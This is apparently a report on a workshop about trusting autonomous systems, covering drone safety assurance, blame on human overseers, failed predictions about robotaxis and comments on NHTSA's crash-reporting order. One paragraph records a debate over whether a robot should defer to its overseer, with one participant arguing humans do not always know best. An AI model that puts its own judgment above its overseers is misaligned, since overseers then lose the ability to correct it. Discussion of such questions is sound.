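A lecturer who spoke about drones said that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority worries about aircraft falling from the sky or landing in the wrong place. On this account, trust in a drone requires evidence that it can do its job and that a failure will do little damage, and a success rate alone would not show the latter. According to McGarry, the developer usually provides such evidence by assessing the risks, adding safety measures, and testing how reliably the system works and how it fails. The regulator then checks the results against its requirements.

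Participants disagreed about how far a robot should defer to the person overseeing it. A doctoral student wanted people to be able to correct a drone, for example by pointing out someone it had failed to see. A participant who writes on-screen text objected that humans do not always know best. The student replied that a system could express doubts about an instruction and explain them. The robot's confidence report would then be partly about its operator.

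A research fellow cited research in which people blamed the human overseer more when an autonomous system made a mistake. Overseers therefore need to know in advance which failures they will be held responsible for. This would matter to Tesla's remote operators, for example, who drove two stuck robotaxis into obstacles.

Experts can also be badly wrong about progress. One researcher at the workshop thought that systems needing no human intervention were probably at most two years away. Five years later, robotaxi companies still employ people to help cars that get stuck.

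The written comments on NHTSA's crash-reporting order are in some ways better evidence of what professionals want, because commenters had to name specific data fields and defend them. IIHS asked for mileage, and the carmakers' association asked for fewer reports. These requests reflect employers' interests as well as professional judgment, but they also show a disagreement over costs. Consumer Reports' 89% figure could not show this because the survey question didn't mention costs.
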